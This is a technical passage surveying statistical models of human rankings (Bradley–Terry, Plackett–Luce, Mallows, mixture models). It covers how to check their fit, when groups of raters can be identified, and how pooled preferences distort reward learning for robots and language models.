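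Using segments of equal length avoids unfair comparisons but leaves the constant added to each step's reward undetermined, so even a model of true rewards can produce a robot that waits forever. Knox and colleagues therefore collected extra pairs in which one segment ended early. Without these pairs, a van trained with the return model drove worse than one that moved at random.

Single-step segments create another ambiguity. They contain no later rewards to discount, so the return model learns the same reward function whatever the discount factor is, even though that factor can change which behaviour is best. This matters for language models because researchers usually treat a whole response as one step. Knox and colleagues show that the usual training procedure makes sense if the learned score is an advantage, because the best response is then the one with the highest score, whatever the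 discount factor.

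## How well the models match rankings made by people

All three models produce estimates even from rankings they describe badly. Some agreement with the data is also automatic, since a Bradley–Terry fit always reproduces each trajectory's total wins and a Mallows fit reproduces the average number of misordered pairs. A useful check therefore compares the model with a feature of the rankings that the fitting procedure did not match.

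### Checks on a fitted model

The simplest check compares the observed pairwise marginals, the shares of rankings in which raters placed one trajectory above another, with the model's predictions. Ten trajectories give 45 shares, and Plackett–Luce has only nine free parameters to match them. An observed share from n rankings has a standard error of at most 0.5/√n, which is 0.05 for 100 rankings and 0.007 for 5,000.

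Researchers can also test whether log-odds add up along a chain of pairs, as Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce require. For example, if raters of the robot's four runs follow a Mallows model with φ = 1/2, the log-odds of the three neighbouring pairs sum to 2.08, but the log-odds for A against D are only 1.64. If raters judge the pairs separately, this difference reaches two standard errors only after about 440 answers on each of the four pairs.

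When log-odds do not add, a weaker condition may still hold. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, set out a hierarchy of such conditions. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time:

| Condition | Implication for A against C |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Exactly 85.7% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 80% |
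| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least 60% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% |

A model satisfies the strong condition if it applies one fixed increasing curve to the difference between two scores, as Thurstone's does. The Mallows marginals also satisfy the strong condition, but they fail the Bradley–Terry condition.

Another check is to estimate the utilities from the same rankings in three ways, using first choices only, all pairs, or the full likelihood. If Plackett–Luce holds, the three estimates approach the same values as the number of rankings grows. If the rankings come from the Mallows model above, the estimated gap between A and D instead approaches 2.08, 1.78 and 1.70, respectively. Researchers can test whether such differences exceed chance by resampling whole rankings and repeating all three fits on each resample.

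To compare models directly by held-out likelihood, a researcher fits each one to some raters' rankings and calculates the average log-probability it gives to the other raters' rankings. For four trajectories, random guessing scores −3.18. On the same Mallows data, the true model scores −2.73 and the best Plackett–Luce model −2.76. With 100 held-out rankings, the wrong model would sometimes score higher by chance, but with 1,000 it rarely would. A higher score shows only that one model is better than another, and both may still miss something important.

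### Sushi, sliding puzzles and dots

Mao and colleagues applied the pairwise check to three collections of human rankings. One contained the 5,000 sushi rankings. The other two came from the tasks with correct answers, in which people ranked sliding puzzles by distance from the solution and pictures by number of dots.

The four puzzles in a set might be 7, 10, 13 and 16 moves from the solution. The researchers kept the steps between puzzles equal and made the task harder by moving the whole set further from the solution. They made the dots task harder by reducing the difference in the number of dots between pictures, down to three out of around 200. Each task had four difficulty levels, with 40 sets per level and about 20 people ranking each set, for 3,200 rankings per task.

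Mallows matched the sushi data worst, with some pairwise probabilities systematically too high and others too low. It uses the same error rate for every pair of neighbours in the reference ranking, but the customers agreed much more at the ends of the list than in the middle. Most put fatty tuna near the top and cucumber roll near the bottom. In the model that fitted best, fatty tuna ranks above ordinary tuna with probability 0.692, while ordinary tuna ranks above shrimp, its next neighbour, with probability only 0.554.

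Plackett–Luce can account for uneven agreement by putting large utility gaps at the ends of the list and small ones in the middle. Its predictions still clearly differed from the sushi data. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the model's assumption that raters' errors have the same variance for every item.

### Giving each item its own variance

The model that fitted better is a random utility model with normal errors. Item j has an average utility μⱼ and its own variance vⱼ, and the probability that it finishes above item k is

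P(j above k) = Φ((μⱼ − μₖ) / √(vⱼ + vₖ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve (unrelated to the dispersion φ). In the sushi fit, sea urchin had the largest variance and tuna roll the smallest. People tend to love or hate sea urchin, while tuna roll gets steady, moderate support.

A robot's run could divide raters in the same way. Suppose raters largely agree about runs A, B and D but disagree widely about C, in which the robot moves fast and brushes past someone. Let the averages for A, B, C and D be 1, 0, −0.1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 2 for C and 0.5 for the others. These numbers are separate from the strengths used so far.

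| Pair | Probability that the first finishes above the second |
|---|---|
| A–B | 0.921 |
| A–C | 0.703 |
| A–D | 0.998 |
| B–C | 0.519 |
| B–D | 0.921 |
| C–D | 0.669 |

B and C are almost evenly matched, so Bradley–Terry requires them to do about equally well against A. Given the A–B and B–C probabilities, it predicts that A beats C 93% of the time, but the true figure is 70%. C loses to A less often than B does because some raters love it, and loses to D more often than B does because others hate it. One utility per run can't represent both facts. The probabilities in the table violate strong stochastic transitivity but satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity. In general, models with independent normal errors of unequal variance can violate the strong form but always satisfy the moderate one.

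The evidence for this model is good but not very precise. Mao and colleagues show the fit in plots, but they give no numerical measure of error and don't test the model on held-out rankings. They argue that overfitting is not a concern because the model has only 20 parameters for 5,000 rankings. That seems right, although a model with about twice as many parameters as Plackett–Luce ought to match the 45 shares more closely. The model is also harder to fit, because the probability of a complete ranking has no simple formula, so they had to use simulation.

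The normal model also matched the puzzle and dots rankings best, where the variances were more uniform than for sushi. At all four difficulty levels of the puzzle task, people were less likely to order two neighbouring puzzles correctly when both were further from the solution. In the dots task, accuracy was about the same along the list at the easier levels, but at the hardest level people were less sure of the middle pictures than of those at either end.

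The puzzle result also shows why a good fit does not guarantee correct utilities. The puzzles are evenly spaced by distance from the solution, three moves apart in the example above. But people make more mistakes when ranking puzzles far from the solution, so both Plackett–Luce and a normal model with similar variances infer smaller utility gaps between those puzzles. A robot trained on those utilities would receive less reward for early progress than for the same amount of progress near the end.

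Ranking puzzles is similar to judging how close an agent is to finishing its task, which is one part of ranking trajectories. That judgment requires some looking ahead, such as considering how far a delivery robot still has to go. But puzzles are still pictures ranked by one criterion, with a correct answer, whereas someone ranking videos has to remember them and may have to weigh speed against courtesy. Ranking sushi involves similar personal trade-offs, but does not require remembering a sequence of events.

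### Sorting with errors

A person ranking a set of clips might sort them, comparing two only when necessary, rather than compare every pair, as in Mallows, or repeatedly choose the best remaining clip, as in Plackett–Luce.

Christophe Biernacki and Julien Jacques proposed a ranking model based on insertion sort in 2013. The rater puts two clips in order, then compares a third with the top clip. If the third clip wins, it goes first; otherwise, she compares it with the next one down. Each comparison is correct with probability p, and the model averages over all the orders in which she might consider the clips.

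With three clips and p = 2/3, a direct comparison of A and B is right 67% of the time, but A finishes above B in 64% of rankings because the rater sometimes infers their order from comparisons with C. A finishes above C in 69% of rankings, compared with 76% under Mallows with the same p. If people sort this way, the odds for a pair judged alone differ from the odds for the same pair in a finished ranking, which Plackett–Luce does not allow.

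El Mesaoudi-Paul, Hüllermeier and Busa-Fekete (2018), in *Ranking Distributions based on Noisy Sorting*, tested this model and their own variant of it. The variant multiplies the probabilities from all starting orders instead of averaging them, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. They used 213 data sets with 3 to 10 items each and compared models by how far the fitted distribution was from the observed one. In a second test, they fitted each model to half of the rankings and measured its distance from the other half.

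| Model | Better than Mallows, all data | Better than Mallows, held-out half |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort, averaged | 60 of 213 | 57 of 213 |
| Insertion sort, multiplied | 170 of 213 | 167 of 213 |
| Quick sort, multiplied | 143 of 213 | 139 of 213 |

The second row is not good evidence that people sort by insertion. The first row is the more literal model of a person sorting, and it usually did worse than Mallows. The multiplied version does not describe a procedure that a rater could follow, because nobody can start from every order at once.

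The multiplied insertion model's advantage over Mallows may come from giving more probability to rankings far from the reference, which real data may contain more often than Mallows predicts. If both models make a three-item ranking with one misordered pair half as probable as the reference ranking, a complete reversal is 0.125 times as probable as the reference under Mallows and 0.157 times under the multiplied insertion model.

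The data sets included elections, film rankings and sports results, so not every ranking was one person's judgement. The counts don't measure how large each improvement was, and El Mesaoudi-Paul and colleagues did not test Plackett–Luce. They also tried a version of the insertion model with a separate probability for every pair. It fitted better than the one-probability version on 212 of the 213 data sets, but on only 188 when tested on held-out rankings, which suggests the extra parameters sometimes fitted noise.

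### A million ballots

In a much larger test, *Can Statistical Models Capture Mamdani's Success?* (Pearce, Lipman and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,071,081 ballots from the 2025 Democratic primary for mayor of New York. Voters could rank up to five of 11 candidates.

Their main model is one that William Benter developed for horse racing. It modifies Plackett–Luce by raising every strength to a power α, which can differ from stage to stage. At α = 1 the choice is the same as in Plackett–Luce, and at α = 0 all remaining items are equally likely. If α falls to 0.5 after the first choice, a rater who has put A first picks B next with probability 0.45, instead of the 0.57 that Plackett–Luce predicts.

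Pearce and colleagues fitted Benter's model and Plackett–Luce with the voters divided into one to six groups. Benter's model consistently scored better on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes a model's likelihood for extra parameters. They then examined the three-group version more closely, alongside a model built to match an election rule that repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes.

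| Check | Three-group Benter model | Elimination-rule model |
|---|---|---|
| First-place votes for each candidate | Largest miss was 3.8% of a candidate's votes | Off by about 60,000 for Zohran Mamdani and 29,000 for Brad Lander |
| Second places on ballots with Mamdani first | Nearly exact | About 266,000 too few for Lander |
| Order of each pair of candidates | Nearly exact | Poor, especially for pairs with Mamdani |

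The elimination-rule model fails the second check because, among ballots of the same length, it gives equal probability to all those that rank the overall winner first. Mamdani and Lander had each asked their supporters to rank the other second, and many did.

Pearce and colleagues judged the models by the size of their errors rather than by a significance test, because with a million ballots even a trivial deviation gives a tiny p-value. The three-group model has only 44 parameters, so overfitting is unlikely to explain its success.

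The study does not settle how well the standard models fit. Pearce and colleagues compared Plackett–Luce with the other models only by overall criteria and did not run the three checks on it. They did not fit Mallows, which they expect to do badly because voters care more about the order of the leading candidates than that of obscure ones. Ballots also differ from rankings of robot clips, whose raters don't usually form alliances.

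### Screen position and long lists

An item's position on the screen can affect its rank. Vanichbuncha (2017), in *Modelling Partial Ranking Data*, studied rankings of animal pictures in sets of ten. The final extended Plackett–Luce model included each picture's starting position and whether the rater was familiar with the species. This is evidence that raters respond to more than the items themselves, though a statistically significant effect can still be small.

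Randomizing the clips' positions prevents most of the error caused by position bias. Suppose being on the left side of the screen adds 0.5 to a clip's utility, and B's true lead over C is 0.69. If B is always on the right, the fitted gap is only 0.19. If each clip is on the left half the time, the gap is 0.65, so the order is preserved and the utilities shrink slightly.

Vanichbuncha also found that Benter's model improved the fit to the animal rankings, as it did for the ballots. One possible reason is that raters tire, so they choose their favourites with care and then hurry through the rest. They may also have weaker opinions about the lower items, or know less about them. We cannot separate these explanations using the fitted α.

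To test directly whether long lists make raters less reliable, a researcher could have one group compare C with D alone and another rank all four runs. With the usual strengths, Plackett–Luce predicts that C finishes above D two thirds of the time in both groups. If α falls to 0.5 after the first choice, the predicted share in the rankings drops to 60%. Rastogi and colleagues provide a suitable test for comparing the two groups. It makes no assumption about the form of the probabilities, but it needs more than one answer per pair from each group. It also treats the answers as independent, so the researcher should take only one pair from each ranking.

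In one test, people's direct choices between two items differed significantly from the choices implied by numerical ratings. The form of the question can therefore change the apparent preferences. Ratings and rankings also hide intransitive choices, which can appear only when the researcher asks about each pair separately.

### Similar clips and incomparable ones

*LESS is More* (Bobu et al., 2020) raised the problem of near-duplicate robot trajectories and proposed giving each trajectory less weight when many similar ones surround it.

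Similarity between trajectories can lead to poor predictions even in pairwise comparisons. Suppose raters split evenly between B, which is slow but careful, and C, which is fast but brushes past someone. Suppose also that 95% of raters prefer B′, a copy of B that arrives five seconds sooner, to B. Bradley–Terry then predicts that 95% will also prefer B′ to C. A split close to even seems more likely, since saving five seconds does little to change how raters choose between speed and courtesy.

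Separate variances solve only part of this problem. Very little noise for B and B′ and a lot for C could explain the answers. But if raters also reliably preferred a slightly faster copy of C to the original, C would need very little noise too. To fit both results, a model needs correlated errors between similar clips.

B and C may also have no true order. Jiang and Nicholls distinguish items that are incomparable from items whose order is merely uncertain, and their model allows the underlying order to leave some pairs unranked. On lists of bishops who witnessed royal documents, their model did better than well-known models that require a complete order. Those lists reflect a social hierarchy, in which two people may really have no rank relative to each other. It is an open question whether people's preferences between robot runs also leave some pairs unranked.

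No published study seems to have tested all three models on people's full rankings of trajectories. Knox and colleagues' delivery-van study used human judgements of trajectories, but it compared two definitions of utility under the same logistic noise model, which it did not test. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* used rankings made by a vision-language model. The sushi, puzzle and ballot results are therefore reasons to check a model on new trajectory data, but they can't show which assumption will fail.

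### The right order from the wrong model

A researcher who only needs to put trajectories in order can tolerate some misfit between the model and people's rankings. Counting majority wins and fitting a Mallows model both recover the true order as the data grow, provided that raters answer independently and the better trajectory in every pair wins more than half of the comparisons.

Bradley–Terry needs a stronger condition than a majority in each pair to guarantee the correct order. When raters compare every pair equally often, it ranks items by total wins, and strong stochastic transitivity guarantees that this order is correct. In the example where C divides opinion, 51.9% of raters prefer B to C. If the operator compares only A, B and C, however, Bradley–Terry puts C above B, because C does better against A and so wins more often in total. If she adds D, which loses to B more often than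 to C, the fit puts B above C.

All of this assumes that errors are random. Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2015), in *Voting Rules As Error-Correcting Codes*, allow errors to follow any pattern. If the raters' rankings misorder an average of t pairs relative to the truth, the Kemeny ranking misorders at most 2t. Measuring distance as the number of pairs two rankings order differently, the Kemeny ranking is at least as close on average to the raters' rankings as the truth is, so its average distance from them is also at most t. Its distance from the truth cannot exceed the sum of these two average distances, which is at most 2t.

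The guarantee is weak when raters make many errors. At φ = 1/2, rankings of four runs misorder 1.64 pairs on average, so the bound allows mistakes in three of the six pairs, however many raters there are. Even a small average error can leave the correct order undetermined, because if half the raters swap the top two runs and the rest are right, the rankings contain no evidence about which half is wrong. Procaccia and colleagues nevertheless report that their method produced more accurate orders than established voting rules on the puzzle and dots data, provided the assumed t was a reasonable overestimate.

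The potato experiment by Liu and colleagues also measures whether a model recovers the right order, not how well it fits. With the full rankings, the Plackett–Luce estimate had an average squared error of 1.45 in rank, or typically a little over one place. Mallows gave more confident estimates, partly because only one potato can hold each rank. Liu and colleagues warn that their example is too small to compare the methods' accuracy.

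Potato Q looked heavier than it was, and most people ranked it too high. Mallows with the Kendall distance gave it the wrong rank with high confidence, while Plackett–Luce spread its estimate over several ranks. Neither model could correct the mistake, because an error that most people share looks the same in the rankings as a true difference in weight. Adding more raters with the same misperception would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

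## Raters who want different things

A single model fitted to everyone's answers can assign two trajectories equal utilities even when every rater prefers one of them. Suppose half the raters like a fast robot and assign strengths of 4 to trajectory A and 1 to trajectory B. The other half find speed alarming and assign the reverse. Each rater picks her favourite four times in five, but A wins only 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or half, of all the comparisons. Bradley–Terry therefore gives A and B equal utilities, and the operator would wrongly conclude that the raters don't care which one the robot imitates.

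*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that no better estimator can solve this problem. If answers are anonymous and raters have to pick a side, a lasting split between raters can produce the same data as general indifference. Asking a rater the same question twice helps here too. In the divided population, a rater's two answers agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 50% if everyone is indifferent.

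With three groups, the pooled preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank runs A, B and C without error, one group as ABC, one as BCA and one as CAB. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Every run takes every place equally often, so Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce both give the runs equal utilities. Under Mallows, the three orders tie as the reference ranking, and the fitted φ is about 0.83, which suggests nearly random answers even though no rater made an error.

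### A separate set of utilities for each group

A mixture model lets each group have its own utilities. With k groups that each follow Plackett–Luce, the probability of a ranking π is

P(π) = α₁ P(π | s⁽¹⁾) + … + α_k P(π | s⁽ᵏ⁾)

where α₁ is the share of rankings that come from group 1, s⁽¹⁾ is that group's set of strengths, and so on. The researcher doesn't know which group produced which ranking, and has to estimate the shares and the strengths together.

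Suppose the raters who like speed care about nothing else. Runs A and C take two minutes and B and D take three, so these raters give A, B, C and D strengths of 4, 1, 4 and 1. Those who dislike speed give them strengths of 1, 4, 1 and 4. If the groups are equally large, all six pairs split evenly, and the pairwise answers look as if raters were indifferent. In full rankings, however, the two fast runs take the top two places 28% of the time, compared with 17% if raters were indifferent.

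Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that rankings can reveal groups of raters because all the pairs in a ranking come from one rater. Two anonymous comparisons may come from different groups, so they don't show which preferences go together.

Zhang and colleagues prove, however, that anonymous pairs generically identify two Bradley–Terry groups if there are at least five items. Unlimited data would then determine the shares and strengths, except at parameter values that a random draw would almost never hit. Fang and colleagues add that the result assumes every pair is compared. Four items are too few because they give only six pairwise probabilities, while two groups have seven free parameters. Five items give ten probabilities for nine parameters.

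Two groups of equal size with exactly opposite utilities are one of the exceptions, because raters split evenly on every pair, however many trajectories there are. Groups that are nearly equal in size and nearly opposite in utilities are identifiable in theory, but a researcher would need a huge number of comparisons to separate them.

### How long the rankings need to be

Rankings have limits too. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that a mixture of k groups is not identifiable from rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer items. For two groups, three items are therefore too few. Their proof gives a recipe for building two different populations that produce identical rankings, such as these:

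| Population | Share of raters | Strengths of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 4, 3, 3 |
| 1 | 30% | 8, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 1, 2, 2 |
| 2 | 80% | 3, 1, 1 |

In both populations, A comes first in 52% of rankings, second in 29% and third in 19%, and B and C are interchangeable. Each of the six possible rankings therefore has the same probability in population 1 as in population 2, so no amount of data can tell the two apart. The raters' preferences still differ, because both groups in population 1 like A best, while a fifth of the raters in population 2 like A least.

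With four or more items, two groups are always identifiable, apart from the choice of which group to call the first. For more groups, Zhao and colleagues prove generic identifiability when there are at least six items and

k ≤ ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!

where m is the number of items, the half-brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. Rankings of six items satisfy this condition for two groups, rankings of eight for up to six groups, and rankings of ten for up to 24.

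Researchers have fitted mixtures without meeting these conditions. Zhao and colleagues discuss a 2008 analysis by Gormley and Murphy that found four voting blocs in an Irish election with five candidates. With four groups, strict identifiability requires at least eight candidates, and the generic identifiability result applies only with six or more. A different set of blocs might therefore fit the ballots equally well.

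Partial rankings can be enough to identify two groups of raters. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) shows that top-3 lists are enough, as are rankings of every set of four. Top-2 lists are not enough alone, but they are when combined with pairwise comparisons. A researcher who has already collected top-2 lists can therefore add pairwise comparisons instead of starting again.

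### Fitting a mixture

The usual method is expectation–maximization, which Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, describe as a loop of two steps:

1. Given the current shares and utilities, calculate the probability that each ranking came from each group.
2. Refit each group's utilities to all the rankings, weighting each ranking by its probability of belonging to that group.

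The ranking ACBD is 24 times as probable from a rater who likes speed as from one who dislikes it, so the group that likes speed gets 96% of the ranking's weight. That group would get only 80% of the weight of the single answer "A over B".

The log-likelihood of a mixture is not concave, so the loop can stop at a local maximum. Researchers often run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. Nguyen and Zhang instead record each ranking as a list of pairwise results, cluster the lists, estimate utilities within each cluster and start the loop from those estimates.

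### Two reward functions for one robot

Myers and colleagues applied a Plackett–Luce mixture to trajectories. Each group has its own feature weights, and the researcher sets the number of groups in advance.

The method also selects which trajectories to show the rater. It draws 100 sets of shares and weights that are plausible given the rankings so far, then looks for six trajectories whose ranking would be most informative about which set is right. A ranking is most informative when the sets make confident but conflicting predictions about it. If every set predicts a near-random order, the rater's answer would provide little information, even if the shares and weights were still very uncertain.

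The researchers tested this on 1,000 recordings of a simulated moon lander and 351 recordings of a real Fetch robot putting a banana on a shelf. They first simulated 100 pairs of raters with different weights, who answered 15 randomly chosen queries. The error of the two-group model fell as rankings accumulated, while the median error of a single reward function stayed roughly constant. Part of this difference is due to the error measure, which compares the single function's weights with both raters' true weights, so its error can't reach zero unless the raters agree.

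With simulated raters, choosing informative sets instead of random ones reduced the number of rankings needed by about 35% on the lander task and about 25% on the Fetch task. Agents trained on the resulting lander rewards also performed better.

Two studies with people followed:

- For the lander, 24 people ranked recordings under one of two instructions, "Land softly on the landing pad" or "Stay in the air as long as possible". The instruction varied at random from query to query, and the algorithm never saw it.
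- For the Fetch robot, 26 people took part in pairs. Each person used her own preferences among the shelves, and the algorithm did not know which of the two had answered.

Informative sets again required fewer rankings than random ones, about 35% fewer for the lander and 10% fewer for the robot. The lander study shows that the method can learn two tasks from mixed answers, but its raters disagreed because of their instructions, so the robot study is closer to real disagreement.

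Neither study shows that two groups describe people better than one well-fitted Plackett–Luce model. The only single-reward method tested on the human answers added up the features of each top-ranked trajectory and ignored the rest of the ranking. On the lander task, its average log-likelihood for a new ranking was −8.23, worse than the −6.58 of random guessing, while the mixture scored −5.91. On the robot task, the single-reward method scored −5.21 and the mixture scored −4.70, but the difference was not statistically significant.

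The number of groups may not need to be exact. In a simulation with five groups, models with five and seven groups predicted new rankings best, and only the one-group model was significantly worse. (Five groups are more than the identifiability condition allows for rankings of six, but the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and good predictions don't require unique parameters.)

### Using the raters' identities

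If the researcher knows which answers came from the same person, even short answers can reveal groups. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) infers a hidden variable for each user from that user's answers and makes the reward depend on it. In a simulated home where most users wanted their bowl on the desk, a single Bradley–Terry reward followed the majority, while the variational method recovered the preferences of all five users. However, the method can need a lot of data, 7,500 pairs per user according to *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024).

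Grouping similar users reduces the data needed from each. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, ask users to mark trajectories as good or bad instead of ranking them. Their method, PREC, assigns each user to the group whose reward function best explains her labels, refits the functions and repeats. They tested it on 30 simulated users with 50 labels each, and measured how well separated the groups were on a scale that goes up to 1. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54, compared with 0.27 for the best method that analysed each user separately before grouping them. With two groups, the scores were 0.64 and 0.62.

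In further simulations with few labels, training on three or five group rewards produced behaviour that suited users better than training on one pooled reward or on a separate reward for each user. Kim and colleagues have not yet tested PREC on real people.

### Different aims or different reliability

Raters who agree on the order but differ in how carefully they choose distort a pooled fit less than raters who want different things. If half the raters follow strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1 for runs A to D and the rest choose at random, A beats B 58% of the time instead of 67%. The fitted utility gaps shrink, but the order stays the same because neither group favours the worse run.

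Despite its title, *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) studies this kind of disagreement. It simulates 100 imperfect annotators for each task, who all judge by the same true reward. *Crowd-PrefRL* estimates each rater's reliability from how their answers agree with other raters' answers. It then weights the answers by reliability, whereas a majority vote would count a consistently poor rater as much as a good one. The weighted answers are used to train one reward function for everyone.

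Reliability estimates can hide a minority's preferences. A rater who dislikes speed gives the same answers as one who likes it but always presses the wrong button. If most raters like speed, a Bradley–Terry model with reliabilities gives both of these raters a negative reliability and counts their answers in reverse, as support for a fast robot. The researcher can't distinguish the two cases from the comparisons alone, and has to ask the rater or include a few test pairs with an obvious answer.

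*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several single-reward methods on crowdsourced comparisons of trajectories. None predicted the answers well, and choosing informative questions worked no better than choosing questions at random. The paper suggests that the crowd held several distinct preferences, but it did not fit a mixture model to test this, and careless raters could also explain the result.

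### Mixtures of Mallows models

A Mallows mixture gives each group its own reference ranking and dispersion. For the raters who answered ABC, BCA and CAB, three groups with a φ of zero reproduce the data exactly, whereas fitting a single Mallows model required a φ of 0.83. Zhang and colleagues summarize earlier proofs that full rankings can identify the groups in a Mallows mixture, first for two groups and later for any fixed number.

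A mixture of Mallows models is a reasonable choice if the operator wants to know which rankings different groups of raters hold and how closely each group keeps to its own. But like a single Mallows model, it doesn't estimate the utility gaps between trajectories.

### One utility per group, or a weighted sum

Once a researcher has found the groups, the operator can keep a separate utility for each one and train a policy on it. Choosing a policy for a new user then requires knowing which group she belongs to. She could pick a setting or rank a few runs, and if she ranked them ACBD, there would already be a 96% probability that she belongs to the group that likes speed. Kim and colleagues favour a few groups partly because a developer may have to validate every policy before release, as with medical exoskeletons in the United States.

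A robot in a shared corridor can't be fast for one person and slow for another walking beside her. The operator then has to combine the groups' utilities, and the rankings don't determine how much each group's wishes should count. The estimated shares only show how many rankings came from each group, which depends on whom the researcher recruited.

The groups' utilities are also on different scales, because rater noise sets the unit of utility. Suppose one group prefers B to C with a utility gap of 0.69, and an equally large group prefers C to B with a gap of 1.39. Adding the utilities favours C. But the second group's gap may be larger only because its raters answer with half as much noise. If so, the two preferences are equally strong and the result should be a tie.

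Pooling everyone's answers avoids choosing weights explicitly, but it doesn't produce the average utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous preferences can't determine that average. Suppose all raters use the same utility scale, and 60% prefer B to C by 2.20 while 40% prefer C to B by 6.91. B wins 54% of comparisons, although C's average utility is higher by 1.44. A population in which everyone slightly prefers B could give the same 54%. The paper shows that a pooled fit follows the Borda count, which scores each option by how often it beats the others.

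Kim and colleagues compare policies by the average utility of all users, the average among the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean. They can do this because they scored every simulated user on a common scale from 0 to 1. With real rankings, the first two measures require an assumption about how one person's utilities compare with another's. The policy with the highest geometric mean doesn't depend on the scale of each person's utilities, but it does depend on their zero points, which rankings also leave undetermined.
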